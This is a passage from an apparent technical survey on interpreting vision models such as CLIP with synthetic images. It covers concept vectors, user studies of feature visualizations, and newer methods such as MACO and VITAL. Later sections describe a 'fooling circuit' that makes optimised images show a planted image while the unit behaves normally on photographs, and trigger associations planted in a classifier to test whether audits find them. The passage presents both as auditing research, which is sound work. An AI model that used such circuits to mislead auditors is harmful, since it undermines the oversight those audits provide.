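Testing the vector on new images matters because a linear classifier can find a direction even for a meaningless distinction. In an embedding of 512 numbers, it can normally separate up to 513 images into any two groups, including groups chosen by tossing a coin. A meaningless vector will fail on new images. Both sets of images should also come from the same generator, or the classifier may learn to recognise a generator's style instead of the concept. Even then, a vector built from generated images can differ from one built from photographs.

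In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) built concept vectors for DINOv3 from SynthFace, a set of synthetic faces with recorded attributes. They then checked whether GPT-4.1 could identify what each vector represents from images with high and low values of v · z.

They graded the resulting names by semantic label quality. GPT-4.1 reads a proposed name and decides whether it applies to each of up to 200 new images, half of which activate the concept. Precision is the share of the images it selects that do activate the concept, and recall is the share of all activating images that it selects. The F1 score combines the two:

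F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall falls when a name is too narrow, such as "school bus" for a unit that responds to all buses, so this measure catches an error that CoSy can miss. The measure requires a varied collection of images, but not the target model's training set.

The correct names scored 88.2% on the face vectors, rather than 100%, because the vectors didn't match the attributes perfectly. The names GPT-4.1 proposed scored between 85.2% and 87.5%, depending on how the researchers chose the comparison images. GPT-4.1 could therefore recover most of the names, at least for facial attributes.

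### Editing one property at a time

Two separately generated images of students differ in pose, lighting and background as well as gender. Editing one image to produce the other keeps most of these the same. For n such pairs, the average effect of the edited property on a response f is

effect = (1/n) Σ_i [ f(x_i with the property) − f(x_i without it) ]

Images made to order can measure how strongly CLIP associates successful students with men, something Kazemi and colleagues' inverted images couldn't do. A researcher could generate images of students, edit each to change only the student's apparent gender, and compare CLIP's scores for the two versions.

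To separate an association between men and students from one between men and people in general, the researcher would score the same pairs on a neutral prompt. Suppose the male versions score 0.030 higher on average for "A successful student in university" and 0.025 higher for "A person". Then only 0.005 of the difference is specific to the student prompt. A second control could be an unrelated edit of about the same size, such as a different jacket, to see how much editing itself changes the score.

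Editing tools don't always follow instructions. InstructPix2Pix sometimes left an object in place, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues got better results by prompting MAIA to replace objects, such as a bow tie with a plain shirt, but still saw occasional failures. Someone therefore needs to check the pairs before including them in the average.

Meissen and colleagues steered an image's embedding instead of editing the image with written instructions. Researchers also steer embeddings to picture autoencoder features, but Meissen and colleagues did so twice, once up and once down. A diffusion model turned the results into a counterfactual pair, two versions of an image that ideally differ only in one concept. GPT-4.1 or the open-weight model Qwen3-VL then received several of these pairs and proposed a name for the concept.

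They tested this on sparse autoencoder features for synthetic faces, satellite images and microscope images of tissue. The table gives the average F1 scores in per cent, where chance is 50.

| Comparison images | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| random images with low activation | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
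| counterfactual pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactual pairs gave the best result only for faces with GPT-4.1, where they beat random images by 1.3 points. On tissue and satellite images, GPT-4.1 did better without comparison images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the method suits things one can add or remove, such as glasses and hats. It's much less clear what should replace the water in a satellite image of open water.

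Another drawback is the compute and data needed to train the decoder. The decoder for faces and satellite images took about three and a half days to train on four high-end graphics cards, and it had to learn from images of the same kind. None of the target models was CLIP, so it is uncertain how well such pairs would work for CLIP's concepts.

In the same study, names for tissue scored 63.6% when they were based on the most activating images, compared with 69.9% when the images came from a wider range of activations. A feature for pale staining, for example, might respond most strongly to an empty slide, which would suggest the wrong name. When testing a concept, it helps to include images that show it to a moderate degree.

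### Rendered shapes and written words

Drawing software gives more exact control than a generator or an editing model. The researcher sets the shape, size, colour and position directly, and can change one of them without altering the rest of the image. Drawn images are especially useful for studying how CLIP responds to written words, because image generators often misspell them.

Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, placed words on pictures and asked CLIP to choose among ImageNet's class names. CLIP labelled an apple with "bee" written on it a "bee" with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle", which wasn't an available label, also produced "bee". When the researchers misspelled "Granny" as "Grannie", CLIP chose the label that matched the picture instead of the word. They also tried a plain shape, a horizontal bar, which CLIP recognised even when it was upright but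 labelled a "ladle" when it was tilted by 45 degrees.

These are single examples, and some change more than one thing at once. A small "bike" written on an old car lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters changed it. Noever and Noever attribute the difference to text size, but the words also changed.

A full grid of images would separate the two explanations. Three words in four sizes and five positions make 60 versions of each photograph, so we can compare different sizes of the same word and different words at the same size. The grid should also include a meaningless string of letters, such as "qzmv". If "qzmv" lowers the score for "car" as much as "bike" does, the letters probably lower it by covering part of the car. If only "bike" raises the score for "bicycle", CLIP is responding to the word's meaning.

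Rendered images are often unlike anything in the training data. A neuron that responds to a black circle on a white background may respond to wheels, eyes or full stops in photographs, so a test with shapes usually needs a follow-up with more natural images.

### Concepts that nobody proposes

These tests can reject a proposed concept, but they can't reveal one that no person or program proposed. A unit that responds to both fog and accordions will pass every test for fog, and no one will notice its response to accordions unless a test image happens to include one. OpenAI found such units when it examined single neurons in CLIP.

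Li and colleagues tested how often an agent, SAIA, finds both attributes that a model responds to. They built five artificial models that required two attributes at once, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five that accepted either attribute. SAIA found both attributes in four of the first five models but in only one of the second five. With the second five, it probably stopped looking once it had found one sufficient attribute. For the detector that accepted either wooden benches or benches on a beach, it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

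The language model behind an agent also influences which ideas it tests. SAIA did worse on models with unusual dependences, such as an apron detector biased toward men, than on models whose dependences matched common stereotypes. Li and colleagues think the language model's own associations are a likely reason.

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly, and images optimised to activate it, can suggest concepts that neither a person nor a language model would have guessed. But optimising an image usually requires gradients. A researcher who can see only the model's outputs has to find candidate concepts by trying photographs and prompts, and the range they try limits what they can discover.

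## How well people can read synthetic images

An optimised image can suggest a new concept only if a viewer can tell what it shows. Published examples are often the clearest ones, so they are weak evidence of how readable such images usually are. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured readability by testing whether people who had seen a unit's optimised images could predict how it would respond to photographs.

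### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

The units were channels in Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each trial went as follows:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit on one side of the screen, and nine that push its activation as low as possible on the other.
2. Two photographs from ImageNet's validation set appear in the middle. One is among those that activate the unit most and the other among those that activate it least.
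3. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the correct answer.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. The synthetic images were made with a pixel optimisation method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, with an extra term to make the nine images differ from one another.

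Ten people familiar with neural networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references they did little better than chance, so the synthetic images helped. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

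The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without such expertise, and covered 80 channels. Participants scored 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. In trials that showed only a single, strongly activating reference image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% or 65% with a synthetic image (the paper gives both figures).

Synthetic references therefore raised the error rate from 8% to 18% in the first experiment, more than doubling it, and from 9% to 28% in the second. Even these figures flatter both kinds of image, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The share of correct answers is then

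p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images | k with photographs | k with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first experiment, nine of each kind | 92% | 82% | 84% | 64% |
| second experiment, nine of each kind | 91% | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| second experiment, one image | 73% | 64% | 46% | 28% |

Real participants also have hunches, so k is only a rough guide. It suggests that people learn the answer less than a third of the time from a single optimised image, which is what many papers print. Showing more images helps, as does including images that the unit responds to least.

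Expertise made no significant difference. Channels the researchers picked for being easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones. Photographs weren't better for every channel, though. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs, while for another it was the other way round.

### Why photographs may be easier to read

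Optimised images are full of textures and colours that people never see elsewhere. Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that the images were exhausting to understand. Participants disagreed widely about how well the images explained a unit's response to photographs, and their average rating was neutral.

The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

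Another possible reason is that optimised images lack ordinary context. If a unit responds to feathers, its top-activating photographs probably show whole birds, while an optimised image may show only feathers. The optimised image is more precise, but the photographs can make the task easier. A participant choosing between a photograph of a bird and one of a lorry can pick the bird because the reference photographs show birds, without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or sky.

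One objection is that the test may unfairly favour photographs, because the two photographs participants choose between resemble the reference photographs more than they resemble optimised images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a model behaves on natural images, so a good explanation should help them predict that behaviour. This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict a model's responses to photographs, but it's less convincing for someone who wants to separate the concept of feathers from that of birds, since the test rarely requires participants to make that distinction.

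### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which copy activated a unit in the network more. The squares were 40% as wide as the image. One was placed where it reduced the unit's activation the most, and the other where it left the activation as high as possible.

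If a unit responds to a dog's eyes, covering the eyes should change its response more than covering the tail. Knowing only that the unit responds to dogs isn't enough to predict this difference, because both copies show the same dog. If optimised images isolate the feature that causes the response, as their supporters claim, they should help people make the prediction.

The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each of five kinds of reference image and tested 18 channels of Inception V1.

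| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| synthetic images | 67% |
| photographs, synthetic images mixed with photographs, or photographs blurred except for the most activating part | 66% to 67% |
| none | 60% |

The differences between the kinds of reference image were not significant. All kinds helped a little compared with having none, and mixing photographs with synthetic images gave no extra benefit. Participants without references beat chance, presumably because they could guess that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time.

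Carelessness among participants probably didn't cause the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. However, the squares were large and often covered several features at once, which limits how much a precise explanation could help.

Photographs lost their advantage in this test. We would expect this if part of their advantage in the earlier test came from context, because participants can't use context to tell apart two copies of the same photograph. But this task was also harder, which may have hidden a real difference. Either way, optimised images didn't give participants a more precise understanding that would make up for being harder to read.

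### Tests on CLIP and other models

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and larger models trained on more data might have units that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine models, including two versions of CLIP. CLIP ResNet-50 has a convolutional image encoder, which applies small filters across the image, while CLIP ViT-B has a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. The paper describes both as trained on 400 million LAION samples.

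For each model, the researchers picked 84 units at random and collected 30 responses per unit. They adjusted the optimisation separately for each unit, because settings chosen for Inception V1 worked badly on other models. They kept only synthetic images that activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset.

With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on all nine models. None of the newer models was easier to read than Inception V1. Participants did worse with synthetic images than with photographs on all seven models where the researchers tested both, including CLIP ResNet-50. The researchers left out both vision transformers, including CLIP ViT-B, because standard optimisation didn't produce coherent images for them. An existing method did, but only by adding so much noise that it amounted to a random search.

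The results for CLIP ResNet-50 are relevant to anyone without access to CLIP's training data, because reference photographs from a substitute dataset, ImageNet, helped participants more than optimised images did. However, the photographs that participants had to choose between also came from ImageNet, so the test couldn't include concepts that ImageNet lacks. Optimised images should be most useful for those concepts.

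For CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the test in a slightly harder form, replacing the most strongly activating photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of activation. In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, about 12,800 would activate the unit more strongly than such a photograph, but it would still rank far above a typical one. Scores fell sharply with reference photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. People who can recognise what activates a unit most may therefore be unable to predict its more moderate responses. For example, they could miss that OpenAI's neuron for Donald Trump also responded weakly to Mike Pence.

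Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had read a synthetic image correctly. Their confident answers were more often correct than their unsure ones for almost all models when they saw photographs, but for at most two of the seven when they saw synthetic images. Researchers therefore have little reason to rely on their own confidence when they interpret optimised images.

In the two CLIP models, unlike the others, participants who saw photographs as references found units in later layers much easier to read than units in early layers. The pattern was much weaker in models of the same designs trained only on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. Someone with limited time could reasonably start with CLIP's last layers, where OpenAI also found multimodal neurons.

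In the 2023 experiment, people found synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes easier to read than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful. Croce and colleagues used similar training to get clearer images from CLIP. People may find those images easier to read too, but the experiment didn't include a CLIP model trained this way.

### Making optimised images clearer with MACO

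If people struggle with unnatural textures, a better image prior might help. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which Thomas Fel, Thibaut Boissin and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits how much fine texture the search can add.

Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large areas of light and dark to narrow ones that make up fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude, r, which says how strong it is, and a phase, φ, which says where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at those of a typical image and searches only for the phases:

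φ* = argmax f( F⁻¹( r e^(iφ) ) )

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the search can raise the activation only by moving the waves so that they line up into edges and shapes, not by strengthening the finest waves. One set of typical magnitudes contains almost no information about what a tiger or a feather looks like, so this prior adds very little content to the image.

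*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that MACO's images still often repeated the same pattern across the frame, especially for newer models. It proposed a method that relies much more on real images.

### How VITAL uses real images

VITAL doesn't maximise a unit's activation. It makes an image whose activations throughout the network are distributed like those of real reference images:

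1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random photographs of that class. For an internal unit, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.
2. Run them through the model. For each channel in several layers, sort the activations at all positions from smallest to largest, and average the sorted lists across the reference images.
3. Do the same for the generated image, which starts as noise.
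4. Adjust its pixels to reduce the difference between the two sorted lists.

For a channel with n positions, the difference is

(1/n) Σ_i ( z_i − r_i )²

where z_i is the i-th smallest activation in the generated image and r_i is the average i-th smallest in the reference images. Suppose a channel that detects stripes has sorted activations of 0, 1, 1 and 6 in the references and 5, 6, 6 and 6 in the generated image. The difference is (25 + 25 + 25 + 0)/4 = 18.75. Stripes everywhere get a large penalty because the real images have them in only one place. Ordinary activation maximisation would often reward the extra stripes.

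For internal units, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. If a unit responds to beaks, for example, grass should get little weight even though it may appear behind most birds.

Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the method reproduces spatial arrangement poorly. Görgün and colleagues report that an image of a Persian cat had unrealistic structure and that images of ambulances and vacuum cleaners were unclear.

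The reference images can come from outside the training set. A separate CLIP model recognised the intended class in 62% of VITAL's pictures when the references were ImageNet's test photographs, and in 67% when they were training photographs. But the references do need to show the right subject. Adding 20 images of other classes reduced the figure to 47%, and choosing references at random, without regard to class or activation, made the pictures incoherent.

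A researcher therefore needs a collection of images that already contains the concept. To study an internal unit, the researcher must first find the image patches that activate it most. Those patches may be enough to name the unit without generating any images.

### Do people read VITAL's images better?

Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 58 people rated how well pictures of ten classes matched the class name, then how well pictures for ten internal units matched photographs that strongly activate those units. Finally, they described pictures of classes in their own words without seeing the class name, and a language model measured how close each description was to the name.

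VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the last one, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics from real images. This is the most convincing result because the participants had no hint about what they were supposed to see. The ratings for internal units are weaker evidence because VITAL makes its pictures resemble the patches that most activate a unit, and the participants rated how well the pictures matched images of this kind.

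The second study had 42 participants and followed the protocol of the 2021 test with covered photographs. It used four classes and nine internal units of a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Method | Classes: correct | Internal units: correct | Internal units: confidence, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Olah and colleagues' 2017 method | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |
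| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |

The differences are small for a study of this size. The percentages for internal units are consistent with 126 answers per method, with 120 correct for VITAL and 112 for MACO. Assuming those counts and independent answers, the gap of 6.3 points has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With only nine units tested, choosing different ones could easily change the gap.

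VITAL's 95% also doesn't show that its images are better than photographs, which scored 92% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. The 2017 method scored 87% in Görgün and colleagues' test but only 67% in the 2021 test, so the newer test was evidently much easier. Görgün and colleagues report no scores for participants who saw photographs or no references at all, so we can't tell whether VITAL's images work as well as photographs, or how much better participants did with them than they would have done by guessing without references.

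VITAL's pictures seem easier to read than those of earlier optimisation methods. This doesn't show that they are faithful to the target model, because some of what makes them readable may come from the reference images.

### Which results apply to vision-language models

| Result | Vision-language models tested | Image classifiers tested |
|---|---|---|
| people predict activations better from photographs than from optimised images | CLIP ResNet-50 | six, including Inception V1 |
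| optimised images give scores near chance when activations are slightly less extreme | CLIP ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| units in later layers are much easier to read from photographs | CLIP ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-B | weaker pattern in the same designs |
| experts do no better than other people | none | Inception V1 |
| optimised images are no better than photographs for predicting the effect of covering part of an image | none | Inception V1 |
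| people read VITAL's images more easily than MACO's | none | ImageNet classifiers |

The main finding therefore holds for at least one version of CLIP, but researchers now often study versions that use vision transformers, such as the ViT-B/16 model that Kazemi and colleagues inverted. Görgün and colleagues got readable pictures from vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and they name CLIP as a next step.

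These experiments also tested images made for single units or classes, not images made by inverting a prompt. Someone who inverts "a nurse" already knows the prompt, which makes it easy to see a nurse in an ambiguous picture. A researcher could avoid this problem by using Görgün and colleagues' free description task, showing the inverted images to people who haven't seen the prompts and comparing their descriptions with the prompts. Adding photographs and images made for unrelated prompts would show how much of the agreement comes from the inverted images themselves.

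## Checking that an image shows the model and not the method

Someone can read a synthetic image correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. An optimised image may activate a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do, so it reveals little about how the unit normally behaves. A generator may also add or leave out parts of a picture for reasons unrelated to the target model. In both cases the picture can look clear and convincing, so researchers need other tests to find these errors.

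### A unit that detects feathers and displays a donut

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised images are deliberately wrong. They started with Inception V1, the classifier that Borowski and colleagues used in their reading experiments, and added a small "fooling circuit" to it. The circuit uses two existing units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. A separate detector, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. Three new units combine their outputs:

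B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose k is 100 (the activations here are invented):

- On a photograph of a feather, E = 1, F = 8 and D = 1. Then B = max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C = max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A = 8, the same as F.
- During a search for an optimised image, E = 0. If F = 2 and D = 5, then B = 5 and C = max(0, 2 − 100) = 0, so A = 5, the same as D.

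Anyone who tests unit A on photographs will find a feather detector, but anyone who optimises an image for it will get a donut.

The circuit works because optimised images are easy to tell from photographs. The researchers trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of optimisation, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They copied the circuit to make every unit in the last layer display the image for a different class. They also replaced D with a fixed pattern to make a unit display the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

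Another method from Geirhos and colleagues needs no detector, because optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. Borowski and colleagues measured a tenfold difference. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, an optimised image produced a response in a face-selective region about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. Geirhos and colleagues added a component to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 classifier. The component stays at zero for activations in the range they had seen on photographs. At higher activations, it dominates the unit's response and steers the optimisation towards an image they chose. The optimised images for all 512 units in the layer were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

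Training a network to resist small pixel changes makes CLIP's optimised images clearer, but it doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. On a ResNet-50 trained that way, the same detector still recognised 99.19% of images correctly, and the researchers could again make a whole layer's pictures look alike.

Most developers have no reason to build such a circuit, but an auditor can't rely on optimised images alone when the weights come from a company with something to hide. The circuits also prove that a unit's optimised image can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs, which raises the question of how closely the two are related in ordinary networks.

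### Comparing routes through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues examined this in an unmodified Inception V1. They used its output units, because each one corresponds to a known class:

1. Generate ten optimised images for each of ten classes.
2. Run them through the network, along with photographs of various classes, and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, compute how similarly an optimised image and a photograph of the same class activate the units. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations.
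4. Do the same for two photographs of the same class and for two photographs of different classes.
5. Place the optimised images on a scale between these two results.

If the three correlations are r_opt, r_same and r_diff, the position on the scale is

(r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A value of 1 means that the layer's activations for an optimised image of a cat match those for a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph's would. A value of 0 means that they match no more closely than an aeroplane photograph's would.

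The values stayed near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third. The optimised images therefore activated the right output, but mostly through different intermediate activations from those that photographs produce.

Any unusual picture might get a low value, so the researchers also tried two less familiar sets of photographs: ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each set were still much more similar to one another than the optimised images were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of subject or photographer therefore can't explain the result, but the optimised images may be much further from normal photographs than either set is.

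Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one optimisation method and the output units of one 2014 classifier. People who see a unit's optimised images can predict its response to photographs better than chance, so the images must contain some relevant information. Their practical advice to use optimised images to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them is easier to accept.

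Passing the comparison is also weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, but the picture generated for it shows a realistic cow on grass. The picture will activate the network much as a photograph of a cow does, and the result won't show that the cow is irrelevant. A diffusion model is likely to produce many such pictures.

The comparison doesn't require the target model's training images. A researcher studying CLIP could invert the prompt "a goldfish" and compare CLIP's activations at each layer for the resulting image with those for goldfish photographs from a substitute dataset.

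### How little a maximum determines

A better search wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even the true maximum reveals little about the rest of a function. Suppose a researcher knows which images give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to guarantee a useful prediction for any other image. Two functions of a single number x, between 0 and 1, illustrate why:

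- f₁(x) stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1.
- f₂(x) rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays at 1.

f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction based only on the extremes is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always guessing 0.5 does just as well in the worst case and requires no images.

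The same holds for neural networks. For any network and any way of interpreting its extreme images, there is another network with the same extreme images for which that interpretation is wrong. Extreme images are enough to interpret only very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. Geirhos and colleagues consider it consistent with people's better-than-chance predictions, since an interpretation can be right for some units, but they know of no way to tell in advance which ones. They note that the theorem also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, so using those instead of optimised images wouldn't avoid the problem.

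Across 84 units of Inception V1, people tended to find a unit easier to read if the first steps of the search pointed in nearly the same direction (the correlation between the angle and the reading score was −0.36). The relationship disappeared when straightness was measured over the whole search path, so this isn't yet a dependable way to choose units.

The theorem also matters when two pictures look alike. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimised images for two kinds of concept vector, on concepts such as "boat", "cat" and "pool table", and found that the two sets of pictures were largely consistent. This is some evidence that the vectors are related, but the vectors could still respond differently to ordinary photographs.

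### Planting a concept with a known answer

When an image suggests an unexpected concept, researchers usually have no correct answer to compare it with. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 false associations in a ResNet-50 classifier so that they knew the correct answers, then tested whether people could discover these associations from synthetic images.

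To plant an association, they briefly trained the classifier on ImageNet with a few images changed. For example, they pasted a smiley emoji onto some photographs and labelled them "bullfrog". Each pasted patch or artistic style affected 1 in 3,000 training images. For objects that already appeared in photographs, such as forks, they changed only the labels, on about 1 in 1,500 images. Together, these changes lowered the classifier's normal accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

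| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|
| pasted patch | smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| style of the whole image | elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| object already in the photograph | fork → "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers tested nine ways of making synthetic images, two of them new. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. For each method, 100 people saw the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

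None of the nine methods helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. No method was generally successful for the style triggers, even though these triggers very reliably changed the classifier's answer. A method can therefore miss an association that strongly affects the model.

The image prior made a large difference. Feature visualization showed no convincing sign of success when it built the image from waves, as in Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. When a small network generated the image instead, feature visualization of the same output units was among the best methods. The planted association was identical in both cases, so failing to find it with one prior is weak evidence that the model didn't learn it.

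Making images for the network's internal units didn't help either. The researchers selected the ten units that most increased the target class's score, but people learned less from the images for those units than from images for the class itself. This is probably because the network recognises a trigger through several units, each of which also responds to other things.

Combining the images from all nine methods gave the best result, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods, since each makes different assumptions about images. They also tried having CLIP choose the answer, which would be cheaper than a survey, but people did better and were more consistent.

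They warn that planted associations tend to be stronger than natural ones, which may make them easier to find. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than a real investigation, where nobody supplies the correct answer as an option. The test covered only 12 triggers in one classifier, and the ranking of the methods might change with different triggers.

People can also correctly identify what a synthetic image shows without knowing why it changes the model's answer. A generated patch that looks like a fork may change a classifier's answer because of its visible shape or because of a faint pattern that nobody notices. To address this, Casper and colleagues' method SNAFUE uses the target model's activations to find natural images similar to the synthetic patch. It pastes them into other photographs and keeps those that most often cause the same mistake. If images of real forks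 also cause the mistake, the visible fork is a much more likely explanation.

The test could be adapted to CLIP. A researcher could train a copy of the model on image-caption pairs in which every picture with a green star has a caption mentioning an orangutan. Inverting "an orangutan" on that copy should then produce a green star in at least some of the images.

### What generators add and leave out

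Görgün and colleagues point out that when a trained generator serves as the image prior, it's unclear which parts of the picture come from the target model and which from the generator. A diffusion model fills the whole frame with plausible detail, so in a picture of a foggy road, the road may look as relevant to the target model as the fog. Their own method, which optimises pixels, makes the target model's contribution easier to see by recording how strongly the search acted on each part of the image and making the weakly affected parts transparent.

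In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured what changes when generated images replace photographs. They built concept vectors for 41 concepts, including textures such as "striped", materials such as "leather" and objects such as "steeple". For each concept they made one vector from 50 to 120 photographs and others from 200 images by each of three generators.

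They then applied the vectors to four ImageNet classifiers. A concept's importance is a score for how much it contributes to a classifier's output for a related class, such as stripes for "zebra". They also used GPT-Image-1 to edit the concept out of photographs of that class, and measured how much its importance fell.

| Average result | Flux 1.1 Schnell | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Photographs |
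|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine similarity of the concept vector to the one from photographs | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 | no average stated |
| CLIP similarity between images of the same concept | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| CLIP similarity of generated images to photographs | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | not applicable |
| fall in importance after removing the concept | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

A similarity of 0.54 looks poor next to a perfect 1, but two sets of photographs wouldn't produce identical vectors either. Let r_real be the similarity between vectors from two separate sets of photographs, and r_gen the similarity between vectors from two sets of generated images. If the sampling errors are independent, then

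measured similarity ≈ underlying similarity × √(r_real × r_gen)

Suppose r_real is 0.70 and r_gen is 0.90. The highest similarity we could expect is √0.63, or about 0.79, and a measured value of 0.54 would correspond to an underlying similarity of 0.68. If r_real were 0.95, the underlying similarity would be 0.58. Astolfi and colleagues plot both kinds of agreement for sets of increasing size, and the generated sets agree more closely at every size. They don't state the values, so we can't tell from their averages alone how much of the gap is sampling error.

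The two vectors for a concept share the same negative examples, which can make even vectors for unrelated concepts somewhat similar, so zero isn't the right lower limit either. To interpret a figure like 0.54, a researcher should also compute the similarity between two sets of photographs of the same concept, and between vectors for different concepts.

Similarity also varied widely by concept and generator, which the averages don't show. For "steeple", all three generators gave similarities between 0.73 and 0.84, but for "cast iron" they gave between 0.16 and 0.31. For "chequered", Flux reached only 0.22, while Stable Diffusion reached 0.66. For "cloister", GPT-Image-1 reached only 0.39, while the other two were above 0.84. A generator that works well for one concept may therefore be a poor choice for another.

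The generated images of a concept were more alike than the photographs, probably in part because every object prompt used the same template, which asked for natural lighting and few background distractions. More varied prompts might give more varied images. If they don't, the concept vector may be too narrow. For example, a set of "metal" images that all show polished steel could produce a vector that misses rusty metal.

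Removing a concept also had about half as much effect when the vector came from generated images, but the scores often started lower. The importance of "spotted" for the class "dalmatian" was 0.171 with photographs and between 0.018 and 0.032 with generated images, so it had much less room to fall. Comparing each fall with its starting score would be fairer. The removals seem to have worked reasonably well, since larger falls in importance tended to come with larger falls in the classifier's probability for the class (a rank correlation of 0.66).

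The study's four classifiers were all trained on ImageNet, and it used CLIP only to measure how similar the images were. The study gives good reason to compare generated images with photographs, but we can't tell from its figures how large the difference would be for a vision-language model.

### When CLIP helps to draw its own test images

Studying CLIP adds a problem that ImageNet classifiers don't have. If the generator uses CLIP's text encoder, CLIP influences both the picture and the score. Let T be the text encoder, V the image encoder and G the generator. A researcher who generates a picture from prompt p and asks CLIP how well it fits is measuring

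cos( V(G(T(p))), T(p) )

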